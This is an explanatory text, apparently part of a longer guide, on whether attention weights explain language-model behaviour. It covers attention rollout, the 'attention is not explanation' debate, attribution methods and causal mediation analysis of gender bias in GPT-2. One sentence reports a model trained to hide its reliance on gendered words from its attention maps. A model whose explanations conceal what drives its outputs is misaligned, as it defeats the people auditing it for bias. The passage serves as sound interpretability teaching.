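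Developers can make the same mistake with prompts for testing bias, since many of these begin with the word of interest. In "She is a nurse", a heavy weight on "She" could be due to the pronoun itself or only to its position at the start. As the line-break experiment suggests, a developer can check this by putting a neutral token in front of the sentence. If the weight moves to that token, the pronoun was acting as a sink.

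### Positions that hold more than one word

An attention map labels its rows and columns with the words of the input. These labels are accurate for the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position also contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions, and induction heads rely on this copying. A line from "She" to "nurse" in a late layer connects the positions of those words, but the vector at "nurse" may by then also carry information about the doctor.

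Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Explain't* that representations in deeper layers no longer correspond cleanly to individual tokens, and that relations inferred from attention maps are therefore artefacts. They had hoped to find heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". They first checked whether positions still stood for their tokens by comparing each position's vector in deeper layers with the token's original vector. The similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

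The perturbation test is a useful warning about judging maps by eye, but the paper gives no numbers for either result. The similarity test also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a vector can turn away from its original direction and still contain enough information to identify its token.

Brunner and colleagues tested this possibility in BERT. They trained a function to convert vectors from each layer back into the original token vectors, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same sentence. On 408 sentences with 21,723 tokens, this identified the original token at most positions, though less reliably in later layers. A second method estimated how much each input token contributed to each position. A token's contribution to its own position shrank with every layer but usually remained the largest. That contribution can still be less than half of the total, because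 dozens of other tokens also contribute, and matching a vector to the right token in a sentence doesn't show that the vector contains little else. The token label on an attention map is therefore usually the best one-word description of a position, but it leaves out what the other tokens contributed.

How the mixing develops across layers also depends on the training task, according to work by Voita and colleagues that Mondal and Jagtap (2026) summarise in *In Transformer We Trust?*. Models like BERT, which learn to fill in missing words, partly lose the identity of the current token in early layers and rebuild it in the last ones. In text generators, information about the current token fades as the model moves towards predicting the next one. Late-layer attention maps of text generators therefore have the least reliable token labels, and many of the models developers want to debug are text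 generators.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace the mixture of information at each position back to the input tokens, using only attention weights.

Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. To represent the information that stays in place in the residual stream, rollout averages each layer's map W with the identity matrix I, a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else:

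A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is usually the average over all heads in the layer. Multiplying the adjusted tables of successive layers gives each input token's share of each final position.

This example uses "Cats chase mice" again, in a model with two layers. Rollout needs three rows of weights to find what the position of "mice" holds at the end. Each cell below gives the raw weight, then the weight after averaging.

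| Row | Cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "chase" | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Layer 1, "mice" | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "mice" | 0 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

In layer 2, "mice" draws 0.4 from the position of "chase" and 0.6 from its own. After layer 1, the share from "Cats" is 0.4 at the "chase" position and 0.1 at the "mice" position. The share of "Cats" in "mice" after layer 2 is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.42 for "chase" and 0.36 for "mice" itself. The layer 2 map shows no link from "mice" to "Cats", but by the rollout calculation "mice" gets more than a fifth of its information from "Cats".

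Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and an algorithm finds the most that could travel from each input token to the final position. In the example, the route from "Cats" through "chase" can carry 0.4 and the route through "mice" 0.1, so the flow from "Cats" is 0.5. The flows from "chase" and "mice" are 0.7 and 0.6. Flow spreads credit more evenly than rollout, as Abnar and Zuidema also observed in their experiments.

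"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should use "key" and disregard "cabinets". The paper measured each word's importance by replacing the words one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the final layer's raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, the correlation for raw weights was −0.11, so they were useless as a guide to importance there.

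The advantage was smaller on a second model, a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema compared the three methods with input gradients, which estimate how strongly a small change to each word would alter the output. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the verb model. They also tried two sentences in which BERT had to choose between "his" and "her". For "The author talked to Sara about … book", rollout and flow both agreed with the pronoun BERT preferred. For "Mary convinced John of … love", flow agreed but rollout did not. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the evaluation for comparing rollout and flow only with raw attention, and for using no benchmark that established importance independently of the model.

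Rollout uses no value vectors, so an attention sink whose value vector is near zero still counts in full. It also skips the MLP layers and assumes that attention supplies half of every position's content in every layer, although the true proportion varies. All its numbers are positive, so it can't distinguish a head that lowers a name's score, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, from one that raises it. Mondal and Jagtap add that rollout ignores the connections that carry information past a layer unchanged, but this is a mistake, because the identity matrix represents them.

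In text generators, later positions can all draw on the first tokens, so both methods favour the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using them. Sinks make the bias extreme. If every position gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token in each of 12 layers, averaging with the identity matrix leaves the other tokens a share of 0.55 per layer, which falls to less than 0.001 (0.55^12) after all 12. Rollout would then attribute over 99.9% of the information to a token that may contribute almost nothing.

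### Changing the weights directly

All these measurements leave the model unchanged. Dangal and Shakya instead raised the attention weights of function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks) and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Other researchers had proposed that such tokens help a model retrieve relevant information from earlier text. If attention to these tokens limits how well this works, more attention should improve retrieval.

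They added a fixed number to the scores of all function tokens before the softmax in every layer and head. The largest value they tried was 2. They then measured how well the models predicted words at distances of up to about 100 tokens. Each seed in the table is a separate run with its own random choices. Changes are in percentage points, and a positive change is an improvement.

| Model | Seeds | Effect on prediction |
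|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement; best change +0.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 tokens; about zero overall |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya also checked that the intervention had changed the attention weights. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). They conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it, and that function tokens matter because of the information their positions hold.

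The shift is puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. In a single head, the weights on function tokens would then rise by as little as 24% only if those tokens already held more than three-quarters of the total. The starting figures are also very close to the paper's averages for all tokens at that distance (0.0113 and 0.0110), so the check may have included other tokens, in which case the true shift was larger than the paper reports.

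More seriously, the check covers only a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where Dangal and Shakya concede that attention sinks could have absorbed the added weight. The Llama results rest on two seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya call the finding of harm to the 3B model preliminary. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, none was trained as an assistant, and all the texts were English Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens.

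In another experiment, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries disturbed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words did. At 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with content words. This suggests that function tokens do something useful, but the content words went into random positions, which may explain part of the difference.

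A retrieval test supports the conclusion less well than Dangal and Shakya claim. The models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. OPT's attention had also faded less by that distance (82% compared with 90%), so the model that kept more attention retrieved more, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what one would expect from the attention curves. Both models improved as the distance grew and attention fell, which fits the paper's argument better, but the spacing between the facts also changed with distance.

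Applying one bias to every head also tests a different claim from the one a developer usually wants to test. The intervention pushed all 768 heads in OPT-1.3B in the same direction, including any for which extra attention to a comma is harmful. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues changed the input to a handful of name mover heads, and both the heads' attention and the model's answer shifted. An average over every head could easily hide an effect that depends on so few.

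## Do attention weights explain a model's answer?

A developer who finds a heavy attention weight on "she" usually wants to know whether the pronoun caused the model's answer. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can show this. The dispute began with recurrent classifiers rather than today's transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Most of the early experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards.

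The LSTM produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to a final layer that picks a label, such as "positive" or "negative". Each text therefore has one attention map with one weight per word, which looks like a ranking of the words by importance. The researchers disagreed about whether this ranking is a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model computed.

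### Two tests for attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on input gradients and one based on how much the output changed when each word was removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.08 means the rankings agree on 54% of pairs, and 0.84 means they agree on 92%.

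They also tested a simpler model with what they call an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so that a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. The table gives mean correlations for some of their tasks.

| Task | Recurrent, gradients | Averaging, gradients | Recurrent, word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Negative film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
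| Hospital records without diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all tasks, the mean correlation (tau) between attention weights and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Long texts contain many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, which Jain and Wallace concede could lower tau. But the noise should affect the other comparisons too, and gradients generally agreed with word removal much better than attention did. The averaging encoder's higher correlations also suggest that noise is not the main cause of the recurrent encoder's low ones.

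For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors and replaced only the attention weights. One negative film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The trained model attended most to "waste" and scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", that also produced 0.01, so someone reading those weights would attribute the same prediction to a different word. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

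For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The weights they found were often close to the greatest possible distance from the originals. For records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the model has little other evidence to use.

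They attribute the other cases to the recurrent encoder mixing information between words before the model applies attention. An invented example shows how this makes the weights matter less. Suppose each vector reduces to one number, with lower numbers for more negative content, and one of three words gets a weight of 0.8 while the other two get 0.1 each.

| Encoder | "what" | "a" | "waste" | Sum with 0.8 on "waste" | Sum with 0.8 on "what" |
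|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Recurrent | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.07 | −2.93 |

With the averaging encoder, only the vector for "waste" is negative, so the prediction depends on that vector's weight. The recurrent encoder spreads the negative signal to every position, so almost any weights give the same prediction. But "waste" could be the source of the signal in all three vectors. Changing the weights therefore tests how much the final layer depends on particular positions, not how much the model depends on particular words.

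### Weights detached from their model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second test. In a trained model, the parameters that produce the attention weights are learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Their search also had a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, giving 179 weights to adjust and only one output score to match.

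Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several sufficient reasons, so finding a second doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both objections, acknowledging that a model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that several explanations might be plausible at once.

The objections limit what the second test can establish, but it still has some value. The test uses the model's own vectors, so if the output stays the same after a large change in the weights, the original weights were not necessary for that output. This is relevant evidence for a developer who wants to know whether a prediction depended on the weight at "waste", but much weaker evidence about what the model would do if training had led it to attend elsewhere.

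Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests, starting with whether a model needs attention at all. They retrained the classifiers with equal weights for every word and compared F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1). On AG News, which involves telling world news from business news, the score was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights. The difference was also small for newsgroup posts (0.942 and 0.934) but larger for the diabetes task (0.775 and 0.706). They dropped the AG News and newsgroup tasks because attention that a model doesn't need cannot explain much about its predictions. The high correlations and stable predictions that other researchers report are hard to interpret without a check like this.

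They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights differed considerably between runs for hospital records of patients without diabetes, so an alternative attention map for such a record is less surprising than it seems. The weights were much more stable on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

Instead of searching text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On SST, one such model's weights were an average distance of 0.62 from the original's, and its F1 score was 0.815, compared with 0.831 for the original. On IMDb, the distance was also 0.62, and the F1 score of 0.905 was no worse than the original's 0.902. The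 Diabetes model was harder to imitate, and the same training setting reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful to another model. A simple network processed each word without information about its neighbours, then combined the results using weights fixed in advance. The table shows the network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

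| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights did better than equal weights on every task, and much better than the adversarial weights on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to the data, in which most records are positive and a few words reveal the diagnosis. They conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter, and that adversarial weights are not an equally good alternative.

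This shows that the trained weights pick out informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on those weights. The adversarial weights scored only 0.592 as a guide on SST, yet the LSTM that produced them scored 0.815. A recurrent model can evidently attend to uninformative words and still classify well, because the vectors for those words contain information from elsewhere in the sentence. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accept this. They confirm that adversarial models exist for some tasks, and say this should caution anyone who hopes to find the one true, faithful interpretation in an attention map.

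Developers can also make attention misleading on purpose. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be trained to show little attention to gendered words while still relying on them. A light column under "she" therefore does not prove that a model ignores gender.

### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the vectors that matter most to the final layer. They did not test whether it identifies the most important words in the original text. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their classifiers assigned topics to questions from Yahoo Answers and ratings to reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp.

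Serrano and Smith found that removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so attention was not meaningless. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed their main recurrent model's decision. As they point out, redundancy probably explains some of this, because any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport. They were still surprised, because this model typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

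They then removed vectors in order of weight until the decision changed. If attention is a good ranking, few removals should be enough. For comparison, they also ranked the vectors by gradient, which here measures how much a small change to each weight affects the decision. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking was the one that changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking was. Ranking by weight multiplied by gradient often worked slightly better still. The comparison shows that attention is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that gradients are a perfect one, because none of these rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest set of vectors whose removal changes the decision.

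The encoder again made a large difference. Models that processed each word separately needed far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients, or better. An encoder that mixed only neighbouring words gave results in between. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation, since both papers found that attention is more informative when each vector still represents one word.

Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their results might not extend to transformers. They did not test multi-head attention or self-attention. Whether the model's decision changes is also a poor measure for a text generator, because almost any disturbance can change which of thousands of possible next tokens is most probable.

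### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards for an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, whether or not the model worked that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers require only plausibility. By that standard, several explanations of one prediction can all be acceptable, and the right test is to ask people. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, which identify the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights are relevant to faithfulness, provided a real model produces them.

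An attention map can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. A map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible, but the recurrent model may produce the same prediction with its attention on "was". A heavy weight on a comma looks implausible but could be faithful if the vector at that position contains information about the whole clause.

Plausible maps can also mislead a developer who is checking for social bias, by suggesting bias that isn't there or hiding bias that is. A map looks reassuring if a model for sorting job applications attends to "experience", and incriminating if a head links "She" to "nurse". Both impressions come from the developer's knowledge of stereotypes, and the developer would form them even if the rest of the model did not use the head's output.

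### Methods that measure a word's effect

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why developers use attention for this purpose at all. They observe that the goal of most papers in the dispute was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. Input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, were designed to do this. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step of it. Researchers were already testing attention by comparing it with gradients, so they might as well have used the gradients.

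A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much that input contributed to the output. Suppose the output is 3a + 0.1b, with a = 0.1 and b = 10. The gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the output is far more sensitive to a. The contributions are 0.3 and 1, so b accounts for more of the result.

This product fails where the output has levelled off. If the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 5 is zero, although x produced the entire output. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over steps from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the input, 5, gives 1, which correctly credits x with the whole output.

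Other methods pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs at each layer, or blank out one word at a time and measure the change. Blanking out words needs an extra run of the model for every word. Attention needs only a forward pass, but gradients need just one backward pass more, so convenience is a weak argument for using attention.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that these methods have limits. Blanking out a word can create a text unlike any the model saw in training, so a drop in the score may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the word. One score per word also cannot show how the model combined the words. They consider it worthwhile in itself to study what attention heads do, and object only to using attention to measure which words mattered.

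*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes more serious problems with attribution methods. In a well-known experiment with image classifiers, many of these methods produced similar pictures whether the network was trained or had random parameters. Pictures that don't depend on what a network has learned cannot explain its decisions. The paper also cites Neely et al. (2021), who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Comparing attention with one of these methods makes sense only if that method is reasonably accurate.

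This weakens the part of Jain and Wallace's case that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. When attention and gradients disagree, the correlation between them doesn't show which is wrong, and Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients are not the "ground truth". Serrano and Smith's removal experiments provide better evidence because they measure effects on the decision, though they can also push a model into states that didn't occur in training.

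### From one attention layer to many heads

Later work often applies these findings to transformers without testing whether they carry over. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace for the claim that attention weights in text generators such as Llama and Mistral do not necessarily reflect contributions to the output. Mondal and Jagtap's review of transformers describes the 2019 results as a systemic failure of attention without mentioning that the models were recurrent. Jain and Wallace also tried the scaled dot-product formula that transformers use and got similar results, but only in a single layer on top of a recurrent encoder.

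Their argument about mixing also applies to transformers, probably with more force, because every layer mixes the vectors again. Brunner and colleagues found a similar result to theirs for transformer heads, where different sets of weights can give the same output. Short value vectors further weaken the link between a token's attention weight and its contribution.

The effect of replacing attention weights is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent classifier. In the recurrent classifiers, the encoder ran before attention, so Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing the encoded vectors. Changing the attention weights of an early transformer head alters the residual stream, and therefore the queries and keys in every later layer. If the answer stays the same, the head may have been irrelevant, or later heads may have compensated for the change.

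Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test also needs adjusting for transformers. A recurrent classifier can do without attention because its encoder already connects the words. A transformer connects words only through its attention heads, so it could hardly process a sentence if none of them were useful. Tasks differ in a similar way. Bastings and Filippova note that random weights barely affect text classification, while equal weights badly damage a recurrent translation model. A transformer may still not need a particular head, so before reading much into that head's map, a developer could give the head equal weights and see whether the answer changes.

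A word also has no single attention weight, because every head in every layer assigns its own. A common shortcut is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that methods of this kind are accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for a player's shortest field goal in a passage about an American football game. One head attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, but averaging would mix its weights with those of two other heads that attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the passage.

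Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It deletes random parts of the input, such as sentences, and records how the probability of the model's original response changes. It then assigns each head a coefficient so that the weighted sum of the attention weights predicts these changes as well as possible. This training happens once per model. For a new response, AT2 only combines attention weights the model has already computed.

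In an invented case with two heads and two sentences, the coefficients reverse the ranking.

| | Head A | Head B | Plain average | 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Second sentence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The first sentence scores higher on the plain average. If the deletions have shown that head A is a much better guide than head B, the second sentence scores much higher than the first.

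Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 was about as accurate as methods that delete parts of the input anew for every response, and several times more efficient. It worked even where plain averages of attention weights were quite inaccurate. They also used it to remove less important passages from the material given to a model, which improved the model's answers to questions. So attention weights in modern language models do contain information about which parts of an input matter, but extracting it requires combining many heads and learning from measured effects. A map of one head, or a plain average over all heads, is not calibrated against those effects.

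AT2 relies on differences between heads, so its success is compatible with the poor results Dangal and Shakya got by changing every head in the same way. Based on their experiment, they warn about programs such as H2O and SnapKV, which save memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention. A token that receives little attention in total may still matter to a few heads that the answer depends on.

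AT2 handles redundancy badly because it adds up a separate score for each part of the input. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either may change nothing while deleting both changes the answer, and the sum of two separate scores can't represent this. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies AT2's approach to regions of an image, with one feature for every head (1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads). The method learns its coefficients from cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so they may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are mostly what developers examine when debugging.

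The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that methods that combine attention weights with gradients generally perform better than attention alone. This agrees with what Serrano and Smith found when they multiplied attention weights by gradients.

Researchers still use attention on its own as supporting evidence. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. The correct answer is yes, but models sometimes get it wrong. In ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, the last token of the prompt gave the claim a larger average share of its attention when the answer was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten and remained so after controlling for the claim's length.

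The result is consistent across models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the idea that the false claim distracts the model, but a claim that is confusing for some other reason could cause both the extra attention and the wrong answer. The result is also an average over many questions, so it is weak evidence about why a model got a particular question wrong.

A developer often doesn't need attention weights for a short bias test. Replacing "she" with "he" in a WinoBias sentence takes one extra run, keeps the sentence natural, and directly measures whether the pronoun affects the answer. Learned attribution is more useful for long documents, where testing every passage this way would take too many runs. Both methods identify the words that influence an answer, but not the parts of the model that turn those words into a stereotype.

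## How is a bias traced to parts of a model?

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change to the input, such as swapping "she" for "he", into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that takes other routes. The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as health care. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and used it to trace gender bias in GPT-2.

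### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) explains the idea with a drug that gives patients headaches. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease directly or through the aspirin. A variable that passes on an effect, as the aspirin does here, is called a mediator.

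The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug. Pearl defines the natural direct effect by imagining that patients get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would without it. He defines the natural indirect effect by imagining that patients don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would with it.

The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero, because it is measured with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would without the drug. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though giving the patient the drug cures them.

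These effects are hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But Vig and colleagues point out that a researcher can run the same language model on a sentence with and without a change, and can set any internal value during the run. In their version, the change to the sentence corresponds to the drug, the model's prediction to the patient's recovery, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

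### The bias ratio and the total effect

The prediction must first become a single number. After "The nurse said that", the stereotypical next word is "she" and the anti-stereotypical one is "he". Vig and colleagues define the bias ratio as

y = probability of the anti-stereotypical word / probability of the stereotypical word

A ratio below 1 means the model favours the stereotype, and a ratio of 1 means it favours neither word. They then replaced "nurse" with "man".

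| Prompt | "he" | "she" | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in y:

total effect = y(changed prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

Here the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A total effect of 0 means the new word left the ratio unchanged, and 1 means it doubled the ratio. For a set of prompts, Vig and colleagues average the effects of the individual prompts. Pearl mostly used a plain difference, which would be 13.1 − 0.14 = 12.96, but Vig and colleagues preferred a proportional change because the ratio varies greatly from one prompt to another.

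### Separating out one component

To measure a single component's part in the effect, a researcher combines one prompt with an internal value from the other:

direct effect = y(changed prompt, component's original value) / y(original prompt) − 1

indirect effect = y(original prompt, component's changed value) / y(original prompt) − 1

The table continues the example for one neuron. The ratios in its last two rows are invented.

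| Prompt | Source of the neuron's value | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | "nurse" run | 0.14 | (starting point) |
| The man said that | "man" run | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| The man said that | "nurse" run | 12.6 | Direct: 89 |
| The nurse said that | "man" run | 0.21 | Indirect: 0.5 |

The last row is an activation patching experiment that measures y. Giving the neuron its value from the "man" run raises y by 50%, so the neuron carries some of the information that makes "he" more likely. The direct and indirect effects add up to 89.5 rather than 92.6 because the neuron changes y more in the "man" prompt than in the "nurse" prompt. Giving it the "nurse" value in the "man" prompt lowers y by 0.5, while giving it the "man" value in the "nurse" prompt raises y by only 0.07.

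Researchers still use this approach widely. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing model behaviour, calls interventions of this kind the "gold standard" for finding responsible components. It also notes that each component usually needs its own run of the model, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components.

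### One design for neurons and another for attention

To test neurons, Vig and colleagues changed the profession in each prompt, as in the nurse example. They made 2,873 prompts by putting 169 professions into 17 sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse yelled because". They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman", so every replacement went against the stereotype. A neuron here is a single number in the vector that a layer produces for the profession word.

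The attention experiments used sentences with two people, in which a head could connect a pronoun to either person. One prompt from WinoBias reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The ratio y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", where each probability is the geometric mean of the continuation's token probabilities. Replacing "she" with "he" should raise y if the model associates farmers with men.

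The experiment measures one head's indirect effect by leaving "she" in the prompt but giving the head the attention weights it computed for "he". If "he" attends mainly to "farmer", the head copies more information from "farmer" to the position of "she". The value vectors still come from the "she" prompt, so the experiment changes which positions the head draws on but not what they supply. In normal use, the model would not combine "she" with weights computed for "he", which is one reason to be cautious about patching in general.

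The attention experiments used 160 suitable sentences from the WinoBias development set and 44 from Winogender, a similar test that pairs one occupation with another participant, such as a customer. For the main results, Vig and colleagues removed every sentence with a negative total effect, along with the quarter of positive-effect sentences with the smallest effects. This left 87 of the 160 WinoBias sentences for GPT-2 small and 101 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version.

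### Total effects in small and large models

The table gives average total effects for GPT-2 in several sizes. DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version, and the untrained model has random parameters.

| Model | WinoBias, filtered | WinoBias, all 160 | Winogender, filtered | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 0.07 | not reported | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
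| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

On filtered WinoBias, the total effect rises from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in GPT-2 XL, though not with every increase in model size. The untrained model scores 0.07, which indicates that training produced most of the effect. The filter inflates all of these figures. It would leave a positive average even if the effects were random, which may be why the untrained model doesn't score zero. Without the filter, the effect still rises with size, from 0.12 to 0.66, and DistilGPT-2 shows almost none. On the professions prompts, however, size and effect are not clearly related.

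Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate their training text more accurately and so absorb more of its bias. Alternatively, the smallest models may show less bias because they barely connect pronouns to people at all. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments with newer models alongside GPT-2 and again found that larger models generally showed a stronger bias. Size was not the only factor, since Llama-3.2-1B showed more bias than the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

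### A few heads in the middle layers

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects on WinoBias than the others. Vig and colleagues replaced the weights of several heads at once to find how many it would take to reproduce the effect of all 144. A greedy search began with the strongest head and repeatedly added whichever head increased the joint effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. On the same test, DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large needed between 6% and 8% of their heads.

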